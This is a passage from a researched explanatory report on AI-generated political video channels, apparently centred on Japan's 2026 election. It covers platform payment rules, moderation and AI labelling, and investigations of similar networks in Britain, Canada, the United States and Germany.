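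Much of the interest in Ishimaru came through clip videos (切り抜き, *kirinuki*), in which third parties edit existing footage. In Sasahara's data, clip videos drew about 1.8 times as many views as other videos, but 26% fewer comments than other videos with the same number of views. The study can't show that editing caused the difference, and its view counts date from almost a year after the vote. Still, the lower rate of comments is a good reason not to treat a large view count as a large following. Comparable figures for the grandmother channel's likes and comments are not public.

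### How YouTube pays

Views bring a channel no advertising income until YouTube admits it to the YouTube Partner Program. Under the rules in force in early 2026, YouTube required 1,000 subscribers and one of two viewing totals:

- 4,000 hours of viewing in the past 12 months, not counting time spent on Shorts in the Shorts feed
- 10 million Shorts views in the past 90 days

Only engaged views count towards the 10 million, so views from people who flick straight past a Short are excluded. Views the maker bought through advertising don't count towards either total.

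Reaching a threshold only lets the maker apply. Automated systems and human reviewers then examine the whole channel, usually in about a month. An unsuccessful applicant can appeal within 21 days or apply again after 30 days.

Only 16 days passed between dissolution and vote, so a channel started at the beginning of that period would probably still have been waiting on election day for YouTube to decide whether to admit it to its payment program. YouTube also doesn't pay for Shorts views from before the maker accepted its payment terms for Shorts. Anyone who earned advertising money from the campaign most likely had a channel in the program before the campaign began.

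The lower tier of the YouTube Partner Program lets smaller channels earn money from viewers' memberships and tips, but gives them no share of advertising revenue. It requires 500 subscribers, three recent uploads and either 3,000 hours of viewing or 3 million Shorts views, according to *YouTube Partner Program requirements 2026*, a guide from AIR Media-Tech, which sells services to video makers.

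For Shorts, the advertisements run between videos, so YouTube pools the income and divides it in four steps:

1. Each month it adds up the income from advertisements in the Shorts feed.
2. It sets some aside for music licences, depending on how much music the Shorts used. The rest goes into what YouTube calls the Creator Pool.
3. It allocates the pool according to each maker's share of eligible engaged views in a country. A maker with 5% of the views gets an allocation of 5%.
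4. The maker keeps 45% of that allocation and YouTube keeps the rest.

Under this formula, ten Shorts with 100,000 engaged views each together earn as much as one Short with a million in the same country and month. That favours anyone who can produce videos cheaply, provided the channel passes the review.

The maker of a longer video receives 55% of its advertising income, according to *｢嫌中｣｢高市｣動画で2週間50万円稼ぐ…動画を量産する60代元国家公務員が悪びれずに放った｢妻子のため｣* (PRESIDENT Online, 2026). The article is an excerpt from a book by Asahi Shimbun reporters about people who earn money from anti-Chinese and pro-Takaichi videos.

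Advertisements on the grandmother videos wouldn't have proved that their makers earned anything, because YouTube can place advertisements on any video and shares no revenue with channels outside its Partner Program. In August 2026, the Asahi couldn't establish whether one anti-Chinese channel it followed received any income, even though the channel carried advertisements and had several videos with hundreds of thousands of views.

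YouTube announced in August 2026 that it would double both viewing thresholds for new applicants from 1 February 2027, to 8,000 hours or 20 million Shorts views. Channels already in the program will also need 10 million Shorts views in the previous 90 days to receive advertising and subscription income from Shorts. The change will make small Shorts channels less profitable, but it may encourage their owners to post more.

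### TikTok pays for videos of at least a minute

TikTok pays creators mainly through its Creator Rewards Program. TikTok (2024) requires members to be at least 18 and to have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Residents of seven countries, including Japan, can join, according to *TikTok Creator Rewards Program*, a guide by the social media software company Metricool.

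A TikTok video has to be original and at least one minute long to earn rewards. Sponsored videos don't qualify, and neither do ones that build on another user's clip through the Duet and Stitch features. TikTok starts counting rewards once a video has 1,000 qualified views in the recommendation feed.

TikTok's reward formula gives extra value to videos on subjects people are searching for, and to accounts whose audiences spend more time watching ads. During a campaign, the names of parties and candidates may well be popular searches. But TikTok's announcement gives no fixed price per view, so the number of plays alone isn't enough to estimate a payment.

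The one-minute minimum would exclude a ten-second joke, but a longer rant could qualify. To reach a minute, the maker would have to join several clips and keep the woman looking the same in all of them. YouTube has allowed Shorts of up to three minutes since October 2024, so a video between one and three minutes long could suit both schemes. The Decoder doesn't mention a TikTok account for the grandmothers.

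### What six million views could be worth

The payment rules allow a rough estimate of what nearly six million views might earn. The amount depends heavily on whether the videos were Shorts.

If the videos were all Shorts, YouTube would calculate their makers' pay as in a hypothetical example on its policy page. Shorts in one country get 100 million engaged views and bring in $100,000 from advertising, of which $10,000 goes to music licences. A Short with a million of those views is allocated 1% of the remaining $90,000, or $900, and its maker keeps 45% of that, or $405.

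At $405 per million engaged views, six million would bring in $2,430, or about ¥377,000 at ¥155 to the dollar. If half of six million plays ended too soon to count as engaged views, the total would be $1,215. YouTube chose round numbers to illustrate its calculation, so $405 is not a measured Japanese rate. Creators who publish their Shorts income often report much less.

But a channel with six million Shorts views and nothing else would not have qualified for advertising income, because the Shorts threshold was ten million engaged views within 90 days. It could have reached the lower tier, which lets fans send money, if at least half of its views counted.

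The operator might have gotten around this by qualifying earlier with longer videos, or by reusing an admitted channel after deleting its old material. The channel could also have passed 10 million views later, but none of these possibilities is documented.

If all the videos were longer ones, six million views would be worth about ¥1.8 million. This estimate uses a rule of thumb of ¥0.3 per view from Rakko Keyword, a Japanese company that sells tools for researching search terms. The rate is a rough figure from a company blog, and actual rates vary with the audience, the subject and the advertisements.

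The channel would easily meet the 4,000-hour viewing threshold, because its six million views would need to average only 2.4 seconds each. It would still need 1,000 subscribers and a successful review.

| | All Shorts | All longer videos |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing threshold for advertising income | 10 million engaged views in 90 days | 4,000 hours in 12 months |
| Do six million views reach it? | No | Yes, if they average at least 2.4 seconds |
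| Rate in the example | $405 per million engaged views | ¥300,000 per million views |
| Income if YouTube had admitted the channel | Up to $2,430, about ¥377,000 | About ¥1.8 million |

Longer videos, rather than Shorts, had the highest view counts among YouTube videos collected from Japan's 2024 lower house and Hyogo governor's elections, according to a Keio University essay (2025). The research team counted only videos of up to 60 seconds as Shorts, however, and in Hyogo the successful long videos came from candidates' official channels and popular political channels. An anonymous channel of AI grandmothers might do better in a feed where viewers don't have to choose it.

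Either sum would be a useful side income for one person working at home with cheap software, but even the larger one wouldn't support a company with several employees for long.

### Political videos as a business

People in Japan were making money from political videos before AI personas became a campaign story. On 17 July 2025, three days before the upper house election, The Japan Times reported on the makers of "highlight videos", short clips from material that parties and candidates had posted. Some wanted to help a party or candidate, while others wanted the advertising income. One maker, a former company employee in his thirties in Tokyo, had started posting in December 2023.

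His motive isn't clear from that description, and political support and profit can overlap. A supporter may come to depend on the income, and someone who started for the money may post more about whichever politician attracts more viewers, so their videos could look the same.

In the Asahi reporters' book, a former civil servant in his sixties said he had moved from anti-Chinese videos to videos about Takaichi and earned ¥500,000 in two weeks. At Rakko Keyword's rate, that would take about 1.7 million views. YouTube later stopped paying him, but he was planning another channel and told the reporters he would keep supporting his wife and child this way. His account is the best available evidence that political videos could pay well in Japan around this time.

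Some makers divide the work among people who never meet. The Asia Business Daily's *'Efficient Money-Making' Among Strangers... AI-Driven Anti-Chinese Content Spreads in Japan* summarises a May 2026 Asahi Shimbun report on one such case. A man in his twenties answered an advertisement for video editing, received finished scripts, and used AI to generate the characters and scenes. He said he had no particular ideology and no grudge against foreigners.

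He had instructions to use the names of real places even when the story was invented, and to make the sound as easy to follow as possible because most viewers were elderly. About six months after he started, he searched for the titles of his scripts and found the videos online, one after another. He had assumed that viewers would recognise them as fiction.

In this way, someone can help make political material without choosing its message or knowing much about its audience. We can't tell from the grandmother channel's elderly speakers whether it was also aimed at elderly viewers, since younger people may find a ranting grandmother funnier.

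An AI persona avoids some of the practical problems of making clips of politicians. A clip-maker has to wait for a politician to say something worth cutting, and may compete with dozens of others who have the same footage. YouTube also doesn't pay for Shorts that merely repost someone else's material. With an invented grandmother, a video maker can produce new footage on any subject at any time.

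YouTube income also helps support Japanese political parties, according to *Merchandise, YouTube Revenues Buoy Japanese Political Parties* (2026), a news report on Nippon.com. Suspending payments during elections, as some have called for, could therefore affect parties as well as anonymous channels.

### YouTube's rule against mass-produced videos

In July 2025, YouTube revised its payment policy on repetitive videos, renaming the category "inauthentic content" and clarifying that it covers mass-produced videos. *YouTube is in turmoil!*, an article in the Japanese magazine FRIDAY DIGITAL, explains that makers could argue under the old term that videos with the same structure weren't repetitive because each had different content, but that the shared structure could now be enough for YouTube to stop payments.

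Strict enforcement in Japan began about six months later. On 21 January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neil Mohan, promised in his annual letter to take stronger action against low-quality AI content. YouTube then suspended payments to many mass-produced channels in late January, just as the election campaign began.

The IT journalist Shuji Shinohara told the magazine that an almost fully automatic system assessed the videos by outward features such as a lack of movement or of a live human face. It caught some makers who had worked hard on their videos but used a synthetic voice. They could appeal, and adding their own face or voice might help. Some regained their income after protesting to YouTube's support account on X, where they could show that a person was running the channel.

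A grandmother channel seems at risk under this rule, particularly if it reused the same woman and setting with a new script each time. But a system that looks for still pictures and missing faces might miss it, because an AI grandmother has a moving face. YouTube doesn't ban the use of AI in itself, so the operator could also argue that the scripts were original comedy. There is no report that YouTube took such action against the channel.

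Losing ad income also doesn't remove a channel from YouTube. In August 2026, the Asahi found that several channels it followed still seemed to have no ad income, but many kept posting. One had published a Short of doubtful accuracy in which Venezuelans thanked Takaichi for a statement, and it was still making political Shorts. The former civil servant planned to change his methods so that YouTube wouldn't classify his next channel as mass-produced.

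The reporters wondered whether YouTube had left popular political and anti-Chinese videos alone for the advertising income, but acknowledged that this was speculation. The January suspensions suggest that it would not always do so. However, such channels had operated freely for at least two years, and the new enforcement targeted how people made videos rather than their politics or accuracy.

YouTube also acts on individual complaints. In February 2026, it banned six channels and stopped paying four more after reporting by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. This helps only when someone outside the company finds the channels first.

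### Election rules and AI labels

YouTube and TikTok both prohibit false information about how, when or where to vote. A video in which an AI-generated grandmother gave the wrong polling day would break those rules, but a rant calling every politician useless probably would not. TikTok also restricts AI videos that make public figures appear to endorse a political position, but these invented grandmothers aren't public figures.

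AI labels are more relevant, since viewers could learn from them that the woman doesn't exist. Both platforms require labels on realistic AI videos. Either the uploader adds the label or the platform does after detecting AI, according to a 2025 article in B&T, an Australian marketing magazine.

Relying on uploaders is a weakness because they may not label AI-generated content. B&T reported that only 34% of Australian marketers who used generative AI for social media posts actively labelled them. Anonymous channels may have even less reason to be open than these professionals, who have employers and clients to worry about.

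Automatic detection of AI-generated videos often depends on metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has developed a standard for attaching a record of a file's origin, which a platform can read and use to label the video. This works only if the AI tool adds the record, the record survives until the upload, and the platform shows viewers the label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the project, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read the data for internal purposes without displaying it.

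In October 2025, Indicator published a test of how well platforms label AI-generated content. Over three weeks, it posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 of them (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool. The companies that responded didn't dispute the findings.

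Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos and published the results in March 2026, the month after the election. YouTube labelled roughly half of Indicator's posts and TikTok about a third. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, so YouTube probably labelled no more than half of such material during the campaign. However, Indicator chose which tools to test, so the rate for the AI videos that Japanese voters saw could have been higher or lower.

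The tool used to make an image or video greatly affected whether it was labelled. In the second test, YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The device Indicator used for the upload also affected the result. One grandmother video could therefore carry a label while an identical-looking one did not, because their makers had used different software.

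Viewers may also miss the label on a video that has one. YouTube puts most of its AI labels in the expanded description, which people have to open, but shows them more prominently on videos about some sensitive subjects. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, found in 2025 that only about half of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok's search results had a label. Users' own disclosures often appeared in long lists of hashtags, where someone watching a one-minute rant is unlikely to look.

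## AI political channels in Britain and Canada that were investigated

No one has publicly identified who made Japan's AI grandmothers. Researchers and reporters learned more about who was behind political YouTube channels in Britain and Canada, and eventually traced some owners of the Canadian channels to the Netherlands.

### Anti-Labour videos in Britain

In December 2025 the Guardian reported that Reset Tech, a non-profit group, had detected more than 150 anonymous YouTube channels hostile to Britain's governing Labour Party within a year. The channels had 5.3 million subscribers, more than 56,000 videos and almost 1.2 billion views in 2025, according to an excerpt from the article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) published.

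The channels used AI scripts, British narrators and alarmist language, and some made fake accusations against the prime minister, Keir Starmer. A British voice would presumably help a channel sound local wherever its owner lived.

These totals average roughly 370 videos and 8 million views per channel, or about 21,000 views per video. The Japanese grandmother channel, with nearly six million views, was below that channel average. A few large channels may have raised the British average, but an anonymous channel with cheap scripts and many uploads can clearly reach six million views.

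The Guardian described the owners as opportunists trying to profit from political division. The number of videos fits that explanation, but someone who wanted Labour to lose could also have mass-produced attacks on it. Reset Tech's totals measure output and audience, not income.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found a similar group of 73 accounts on TikTok. Of these, 39 falsely claimed that the British government was about to impose a nationwide curfew. One deepfake, which drew 430,000 views, showed Starmer announcing that everyone would have to stay at home from 11 pm. The accounts probably didn't all invent the same curfew independently, but they could have copied a successful video without having the same owner.

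### False election stories in Canada

Mark Carney's Liberals stayed in government after Canada's federal election of 28 April 2025 but without a majority, and a few districts were very close. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, then found 42 AI-generated YouTube channels posing as Canadian news outlets. Its July 2025 report, *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada*, describes the videos as cheaply made, with little quality control.

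The lab collected 771 of the channels' videos about Canada and used software to group them by the meaning of their titles. The main topics were support for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre, separatism in western Canada, and Alberta premier Danielle Smith's stand against the federal government. The election recount came up repeatedly across these topics. The scripts were less favourable to Carney than to Poilievre or Smith, according to a measure the lab calls approximate.

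Twenty-three videos cast doubt on how officials had run the election. Some claimed that advance votes for the Liberals had surged inexplicably in Halton Hills, although Elections Canada did not publish advance votes by party. Seventeen alleged missing or surplus ballots in Vancouver South, a district that no longer existed under that name. DFRLab suggests that the AI may have made up the Vancouver story while writing the script. If so, the person running the channel could have spread the false story without planning to, by uploading the script unchecked.

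Repeated content was the clearest sign that channels were connected. Within a few days, three channels posted videos with the same title, about Carney crying over a ruling by the governor general. The scripts differed only slightly in wording. The most popular version drew 220,000 views.

Together, the videos had more than five million views before YouTube acted, and people also shared them in Facebook groups. YouTube suspended most of the channels during DFRLab's investigation. The lab has screenshots of a dozen that were still active on 13 June, which means many of the suspensions came in the five weeks before it published.

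### Actors instead of avatars

In August 2025, a few weeks after YouTube tightened its payment rule on mass-produced videos, channels with similar headlines began using real people as presenters. The Canadian Press news agency examined three of them, according to Global News' *‘Spam’ videos use actors to spread fake Canadian political, western separatism content*. Reverse image searches led to websites where the presenters advertised themselves as actors or voiceover artists. A "reporter" on the Canadian Reporter channel was a voice actor in Pennsylvania.

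The timing suggests that the owners wanted to avoid the new rule, though they may also have noticed that audiences prefer a human face. One viewer commented that the presenter made the channel feel less like clickbait.

YouTube confirmed on 24 October that it had terminated all three operations' channels for spam, deceptive practices and scams. Before the end of the month, a Canadian Reporter channel with 60,000 subscribers was back online and posting about western separation.

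The same name was the starting point for a larger investigation at the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian university research project. For *Slopaganda*, Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) searched YouTube for the Canadian Reporter's video titles and found more than 1,000 channels. They narrowed these to 35 with nearly identical phrasing by comparing titles by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They then checked the 35 by hand and removed any that seemed genuine or had another main subject, leaving 20 channels about Alberta's possible secession, with 4,474 videos and nearly 40 million views.

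The researchers chose channels with similar titles, so that similarity is weak evidence that the channels were working together. Their other findings are more useful evidence. The channels shared more than 25,000 segments of news footage, which the researchers matched by sound, and each channel's videos were unusually uniform in length and speaking speed. Four presenters on different channels recorded almost the same introduction.

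The narrators also made mistakes a local commentator would be unlikely to make. One called the Alberta Prosperity Project the "Atlanta prosperity project", and another read the word "cough" aloud where the script presumably called for a cough. The most popular Canadian Reporter video, with 710,000 views, claimed that 65% of Albertans supported separation or joining the United States, which no published poll had found.

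### Who owned the Canadian channels

In April 2026, Ross and colleagues could not establish who ran the network or why. They thought political influence was a plausible motive, partly because of how the videos differed from those of real Alberta separatists. A language model classified the transcripts minute by minute and labelled 7% of segments in the network's videos that mentioned Alberta as favouring joining the United States, compared with 0.6% for the real separatists.

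Reporters at CBC News, part of Canada's public broadcaster, then looked for the channels' owners. X accounts associated with some of the channels had been set up in the Netherlands, which was a clue but not enough to identify the owners. The reporters also found a presenter from Calgary who had read a script about Alberta separatism as an audition. He heard nothing more, but the recording appeared on YouTube. He gave CBC the scripts and his contacts, and said people from the Netherlands had hired him. In Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Report exposes overseas YouTube misinformation network cashing in on US-Canadian tensions* (2026), CBC reporter Eric Szeto says at least three channels had Dutch connections and the motive was money.

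Dutch News' *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026) reports that one of three Dutch nationals admitted involvement to the broadcaster BNR, while the other two denied it. All three had links to Faceless Education Community, an online course on making money from anonymous YouTube channels. The course's operators denied intending to influence politics.

The man who spoke to BNR also denied being part of a coordinated network, according to Pixel Envy's *Dutch Broadcaster Confirms Identity of Someone Running an Alberta Separatist YouTube Channel*, a technology blogger's account of the interview. He said the videos looked alike because channels copied each other. This explanation is convenient for him, but it isn't absurd, since people who take the same course may well choose the same subjects and methods. It is less convincing for the nearly identical introductions,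 which suggest that at least some of the channels shared a script supplier or an owner.

Pixel Envy used an online calculator to estimate the Canadian Reporter's advertising income at between $3,960 and $63,360 a year, based on about 44,000 views a day. The range is wide because the calculator had no data on what advertisers paid. The channel also sold monthly subscriptions for $1.50 to $10.50 and had a donation page. These are better evidence than the income estimate that the owner wanted money, because someone had to set them up.

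YouTube said it had closed 30 channels after reviewing the findings. By September, Ross, Steel and colleagues had linked the network to a Dutch operation that made such channels for revenue (*Alberta's Referendum, Online*, 2026). The extreme content was apparently there because it attracted viewers, although it had seemed to point to a political campaign.

An account can stick to one political line for business reasons. During the 2016 American election, teenagers in Macedonia created hundreds of pro-Trump accounts because pro-Clinton ones attracted less engagement, the communications researcher Yotam Ophir told Buffalo Toronto Public Media.

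### War news and nearly two billion views

In March 2026 DFRLab described a much larger group of 26 channels that published news in English and Russian about the war in Ukraine and other conflicts. According to its report, *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, they had almost two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion views. One channel accounted for over a billion of those views, and the smallest had 13 subscribers.

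Most of the videos had synthetic voices, and five channels used AI-generated newsreaders. The videos mixed real news with invented events, such as the complete destruction of a Ukrainian port at Mykolaiv. On at least one channel, the video descriptions still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits.

The 1.8 billion figure includes all views since the channels were created. The oldest account dates from 2007, and DFRLab thinks the owners may have repurposed some older accounts in 2025, so the total could include views of unrelated videos.

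Several channels changed subjects at about the same time. They concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then moved to Ukraine, and some later turned to Iran. DFRLab interprets these changes as tests of which subjects attracted the most engagement. Eight channels also stopped posting and started again together. This is stronger evidence of a connection than the changes of subject, because news organisations also change subjects as events unfold.

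DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not determine whether YouTube shared the ad revenue with the channels' owners. On 23 March, 23 of the 26 channels were still active.

The same production methods can serve a political campaign. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* describes more than 29 YouTube accounts that published AI-generated videos about world politics between March and December 2025. They used standard templates, synthetic narration and stock footage, and typically posted about two videos a day. The report classifies them as an influence operation, though their uploads would be hard to tell apart from those of a business.

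### A network with a visible owner

An American case offers stronger evidence of a business. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026), an investigation for the news site Semafor, traced a network of channels attacking Democratic politicians to a recent graduate, Caleb Chan. The network's videos had more than 45 million views.

Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, first noticed repeated phrases and the same music on ten channels. One channel's page linked to another's, and a presenter once introduced himself by the wrong name. Semafor then found job advertisements from Chan's companies, including one that offered presenters $26 per video. An actor said one of those companies was the broker that hired him. Semafor also found an internal dashboard that tracked several of the channels and labelled them "anti-Dem".

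The same bearded presenter had first appeared on an anti-Trump channel. That channel stopped posting when its audience declined, and he reappeared a few weeks later on a pro-Trump one. Chan denied any connection with the pro-Trump channel. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) reports that YouTube terminated 20 channels after Semafor published its investigation in September 2026. Chan then claimed to have had the political purpose of exposing "hypocritical socialists".

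YouTube had grounds to remove such channels whatever their owners believed. YouTube's *Spam Policy*, as it stood in mid-2026, bans using AI to produce large numbers of similar videos with minimal changes, and applies to coordinated networks. Termination is a harsher penalty than losing advertising income. Under YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, the owner may not run any other channel and YouTube may withhold unpaid earnings.

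The ban on new channels is harder to enforce when owners are anonymous and can start again cheaply. Chan wrote on X that the company had lost 95% of its channels in January, but by April claimed to have more than 106 running.

### What would connect the grandmothers to this business

Like the British and Canadian channels, the grandmother channel used AI speakers to talk about politics. But its grandmothers ranted, while most of the British and Canadian videos imitated news or political commentary. Nobody has reported another channel with the same scripts or owner as the grandmother channel.

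Someone who knew the channel's name could investigate much of this from public information. The evidence would vary in strength:

| Evidence on the grandmother channel | What it would suggest | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several similar uploads a day | Mass production | One enthusiast with good software |
| The same scripts on other channels | A shared supplier or owner | Copying |
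| Links to other channels, or another channel's logo left in a video | A common owner | Cooperation between separate makers |
| Unrelated subjects before or after the election | A search for whatever draws viewers | A new owner bought the account |
| Advertisements | YouTube considers the videos suitable for advertising | The owner receives none of the income |
| Paid memberships or a donation page | An attempt to earn money | Fundraising for a political cause |
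| Job advertisements, payment records or an owner's admission | Who paid for the videos and perhaps why | A false or incomplete account |

The upload history would be a good place to start. If the channel had posted celebrity gossip until January and switched to politics when Takaichi called the election, a commercial motive would be much more likely. If it had posted only about politics and stopped on 8 February, a campaign would seem more plausible, although the owner might also have lost interest or access to advertising income.

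A researcher could then search YouTube for the channel's titles, as Ross and colleagues did, and compare the sound and wording of any matches. Shared scripts would be more informative if they appeared on different channels within minutes, before anyone had much time to copy them. Mispronounced names would be weaker evidence than in Canada because many Japanese names have several possible readings, so speech software can get them wrong even when its user is Japanese.

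Public information would probably not establish who received any money. The Canadian case depended on a presenter who kept his messages and was willing to talk, but an AI grandmother channel has no presenter to interview. The closest equivalent would be a freelance scriptwriter or video editor, like the young man who made anti-Chinese videos for a client he had never met. Otherwise, a researcher would need YouTube's records of who owned the channel and whether it was paid.

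The public evidence may also disappear. Ross and colleagues saw channels delete their political videos during the study and reuse the accounts for other subjects, such as true crime. If the grandmother channel's owner has done the same, the videos may be gone even if someone finds the account.

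## Invented political speakers in the United States and Germany

Whoever made the Japanese grandmother videos invented women to speak the words, though they could have had a synthetic voice read the script over stock footage, as anonymous news channels often do. Cases from the United States and Germany in 2026 give some idea of what an invented speaker adds. One American business drew a large audience by hiring actors instead.

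### Pro-Trump influencers on TikTok

*Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), a New York Times article by Tiffany Hsu reprinted in The Star, describes three TikTok videos of women who do not exist. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court each tell viewers that if they support Trump, they have just made a friend. All three videos have the same ungrammatical caption.

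The newspaper began tracking such posts in January 2026, ahead of the November midterm elections, and found at least 304 TikTok accounts that shared them. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) at Purdue University found another dozen accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and Eric Nelson, an analyst at the security company Alethea, found nine on YouTube. Many more may have gone unnoticed. Some of these 325 accounts may have had the same maker, and some used the same characters, such as a woman in a wheelchair and a blonde on a farm, who each appeared on several accounts.

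Most of the characters were very good-looking but ordinary men and women who gazed flirtatiously into the camera while talking about abortion, the war in Iran or the singer Bad Bunny. Alethea says they were designed to look like everyday supporters. Some were less glamorous. *A.I.-Generated Fake Influencers Are Pushing Pro-Trump Messaging*, an article on the website of the Rickey Smiley Morning Show, an American radio programme, describes a Black woman in military uniform, a Black man in work clothes and an older Black woman who all bet that they could get a Trump supporter from every state to comment.

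That line gives no argument for Trump but includes a request for comments, which can help a video spread. The line about making a friend is also a way to get people to reply or follow. This suggests the maker wanted engagement, though a show of support can also help a campaign. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI, told the newspaper that the number of videos seemed designed to give a false sense of majority opinion. The variety of faces adds to that impression, as it does in fake street interviews.

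Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, a co-director of GRAIL, suggested that some makers were also adjusting their characters to suit particular audiences. One account began in early February with a brown-eyed brunette in a car. Her appearance changed six times over the next 37 videos, at one point to blond hair and blue eyes. The maker may have been testing which face drew the most views, or may have had trouble getting the software to keep her appearance consistent.

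Zuhair Lakhani, whose company Doublespeed runs synthetic influencers for advertisers, estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 to generate, though he has a reason to make such services sound cheap. At that price, the 37 videos would have cost $37 to $111. If each of the 304 TikTok accounts had posted 37 videos, the total would have been roughly $11,000 to $34,000. Either a small spam business or a political campaign could easily afford this, so the cost doesn't help identify who paid.

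The makers remain unknown. Most accounts claimed to be based in American states, but their captions contained errors such as "presidont". One character spoke with a heavy foreign accent in her first two videos, on 15 January, and with an American accent the next day. The mistakes suggest that people outside the United States did some of the work. They could have been working for themselves, for a foreign government or for an American client. A spokesman for the Republican National Committee said the committee was not involved.

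TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, found "zero indication of covert influence operations" and concluded that spammers were running them to attract engagement. It said it was removing the accounts. TikTok has account records that outsiders can't see, so its conclusion deserves some weight, although it did not identify the spammers in its statement. YouTube said it was reviewing the channels and terminating any that broke its rules on spam and deception. None of the accounts the newspaper reviewed had disclosed that their characters were AI-generated.

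Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. The character whose accent changed had more than 51,000 followers on TikTok, and Donald Trump reposted a video in which she made unfounded claims about California's governor. Tani (2026) reports in *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* that Trump had also posted two clips in January from a YouTube account that falsely reported the closure of hundreds of Walmart stores in California. A president who reposts such a video endorses an invented speaker, and the view count on the original may leave out much of the repost's audience.

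Researchers told Hsu that comments suggested many users took the characters for real people, though bots may have inflated the engagement. Neither the researchers nor the newspaper found a similar left-wing network. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* presents the accounts as part of a wider trend that includes the fakes in Japan's election, but reports no connection between their creators.

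### German experts who do not exist

Invented speakers in Germany posed as experts. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' make up large network of German political videos* (September 2026) reported on 47 YouTube channels whose artificial presenters discussed wars, geopolitics and German politics. The research came from CeMAS, a German non-profit that studies disinformation and extremism. *This Expert Does Not Exist* (Frühwirth, 2026) analysed 38 of the channels.

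Those channels published 1,876 videos between December 2025 and 7 August 2026, according to *Diese Expert:innen gibt es nicht* (Wannenmacher, 2026), an article for the Austrian fact-checking organisation Mimikama. The channels had about 7.55 million views, 66,168 subscribers and 29,399 comments.

The German videos averaged only about 4,000 views each, and the channels about 200,000. The Japanese grandmother channel alone had nearly four-fifths as many views as all 38 German channels combined. But the grandmother videos may have been Shorts, which the German study excluded and for which YouTube counts views more loosely.

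Most of the German videos dealt with international affairs, such as the wars in Iran and Ukraine, but 795 videos on 32 channels covered domestic politics. These repeatedly described a country in unstoppable crisis, a failing government and the rise of the far-right party AfD. Gloomy forecasts, like the grandmothers' rants in Japan, are hard to fact-check, and Wannenmacher notes that not every video contained a provably false claim.

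Overall, 93% of the videos were about politics or geopolitics. Frühwirth began by looking for channels about China and geopolitics and could have missed channels on other subjects, so this figure doesn't show that AI presenters on YouTube mostly talk about politics.

Wannenmacher argues that the German channels deceive viewers mainly through the number of apparent experts. It's reasonable to take a conclusion more seriously when several specialists reach it independently, but if one group supplies all their scripts, ten experts provide no more evidence than one. The channels imitated agreement among people who had studied the subject, unlike the pro-Trump accounts, which imitated a crowd of ordinary supporters.

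The same AI characters appeared on different channels, many of which had similar registration dates and the same design mistakes. CeMAS considers it highly likely that the channels were coordinated. One video about how the clips were made showed software menus in Cyrillic and a keyboard with both Latin and Cyrillic letters. This suggests that Russian speakers were involved, but it does not establish a link to the Russian state. It is not known who ran and paid for the channels, or whether they wanted money, political influence or both.

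Frühwirth found that the channels could stay on YouTube for months despite obvious signs of coordination. Five of the 47 had disappeared or become partly inaccessible by the time of the analysis, but Wannenmacher does not say whether YouTube or the owners were responsible. He criticises YouTube's small AI label, from which viewers can't reliably tell whether somebody altered a few details or invented the whole person.

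An invented newsreader can similarly make a false claim seem authoritative. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Propaganda vor den Landtagswahlen* (2026) describes a YouTube video, posted before the Saxony-Anhalt state election, in which an AI newsreader warned that the established parties could manipulate postal votes to cheat the AfD of victory. The story was made up. The newspaper called the video one of many of its kind. No one has connected it to the channels in the CeMAS study.

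Makers can also use deepfakes of real people, who already have the authority and audience that an invented speaker has to build. In *Pundit by Prompt*, a study for the network analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 140 YouTube channels with deepfakes of real journalists, academics and business leaders, including the American television host Rachel Maddow. They also found about 150 other accounts and channels, on YouTube and elsewhere, that used a recurring cast of invented commentators.

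### Real actors reading AI scripts

William, a middle-aged character played by a real actor, sits at his kitchen table and talks to the camera about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. One of his videos, about celebrities supposedly leaving the city, quickly passed 474,000 views. William was one of the presenters in Caleb Chan's network, which Tani exposed. The network's 45 million views were about six times the total for the German AI experts.

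The scripts appeared to be at least partly AI-generated and were often nearly identical. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", and five opened and closed their videos with the same words. The titles were often more dramatic than the contents. One title described Mamdani as panicking about hotel closures, but the video included no such claim.

Riddance AI's founders, Jeremy Carrasco and Mason Broxham, think the network's owner used actors to avoid YouTube's AI labels. This is plausible, because an actor reading a chatbot's script is not a synthetic person. Yet viewers can still mistake the script for William's own opinions, much as they can with an AI grandmother. The actor told Semafor that the videos were paid advertisements and that he did not know who was paying.

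Another presenter said he owned his channels and that the videos expressed his political views, but he admitted lying about where he lived. He did not answer later questions about his channels' links to the others. It can be hard to tell whose opinions a video expresses, even when a real person presents it.

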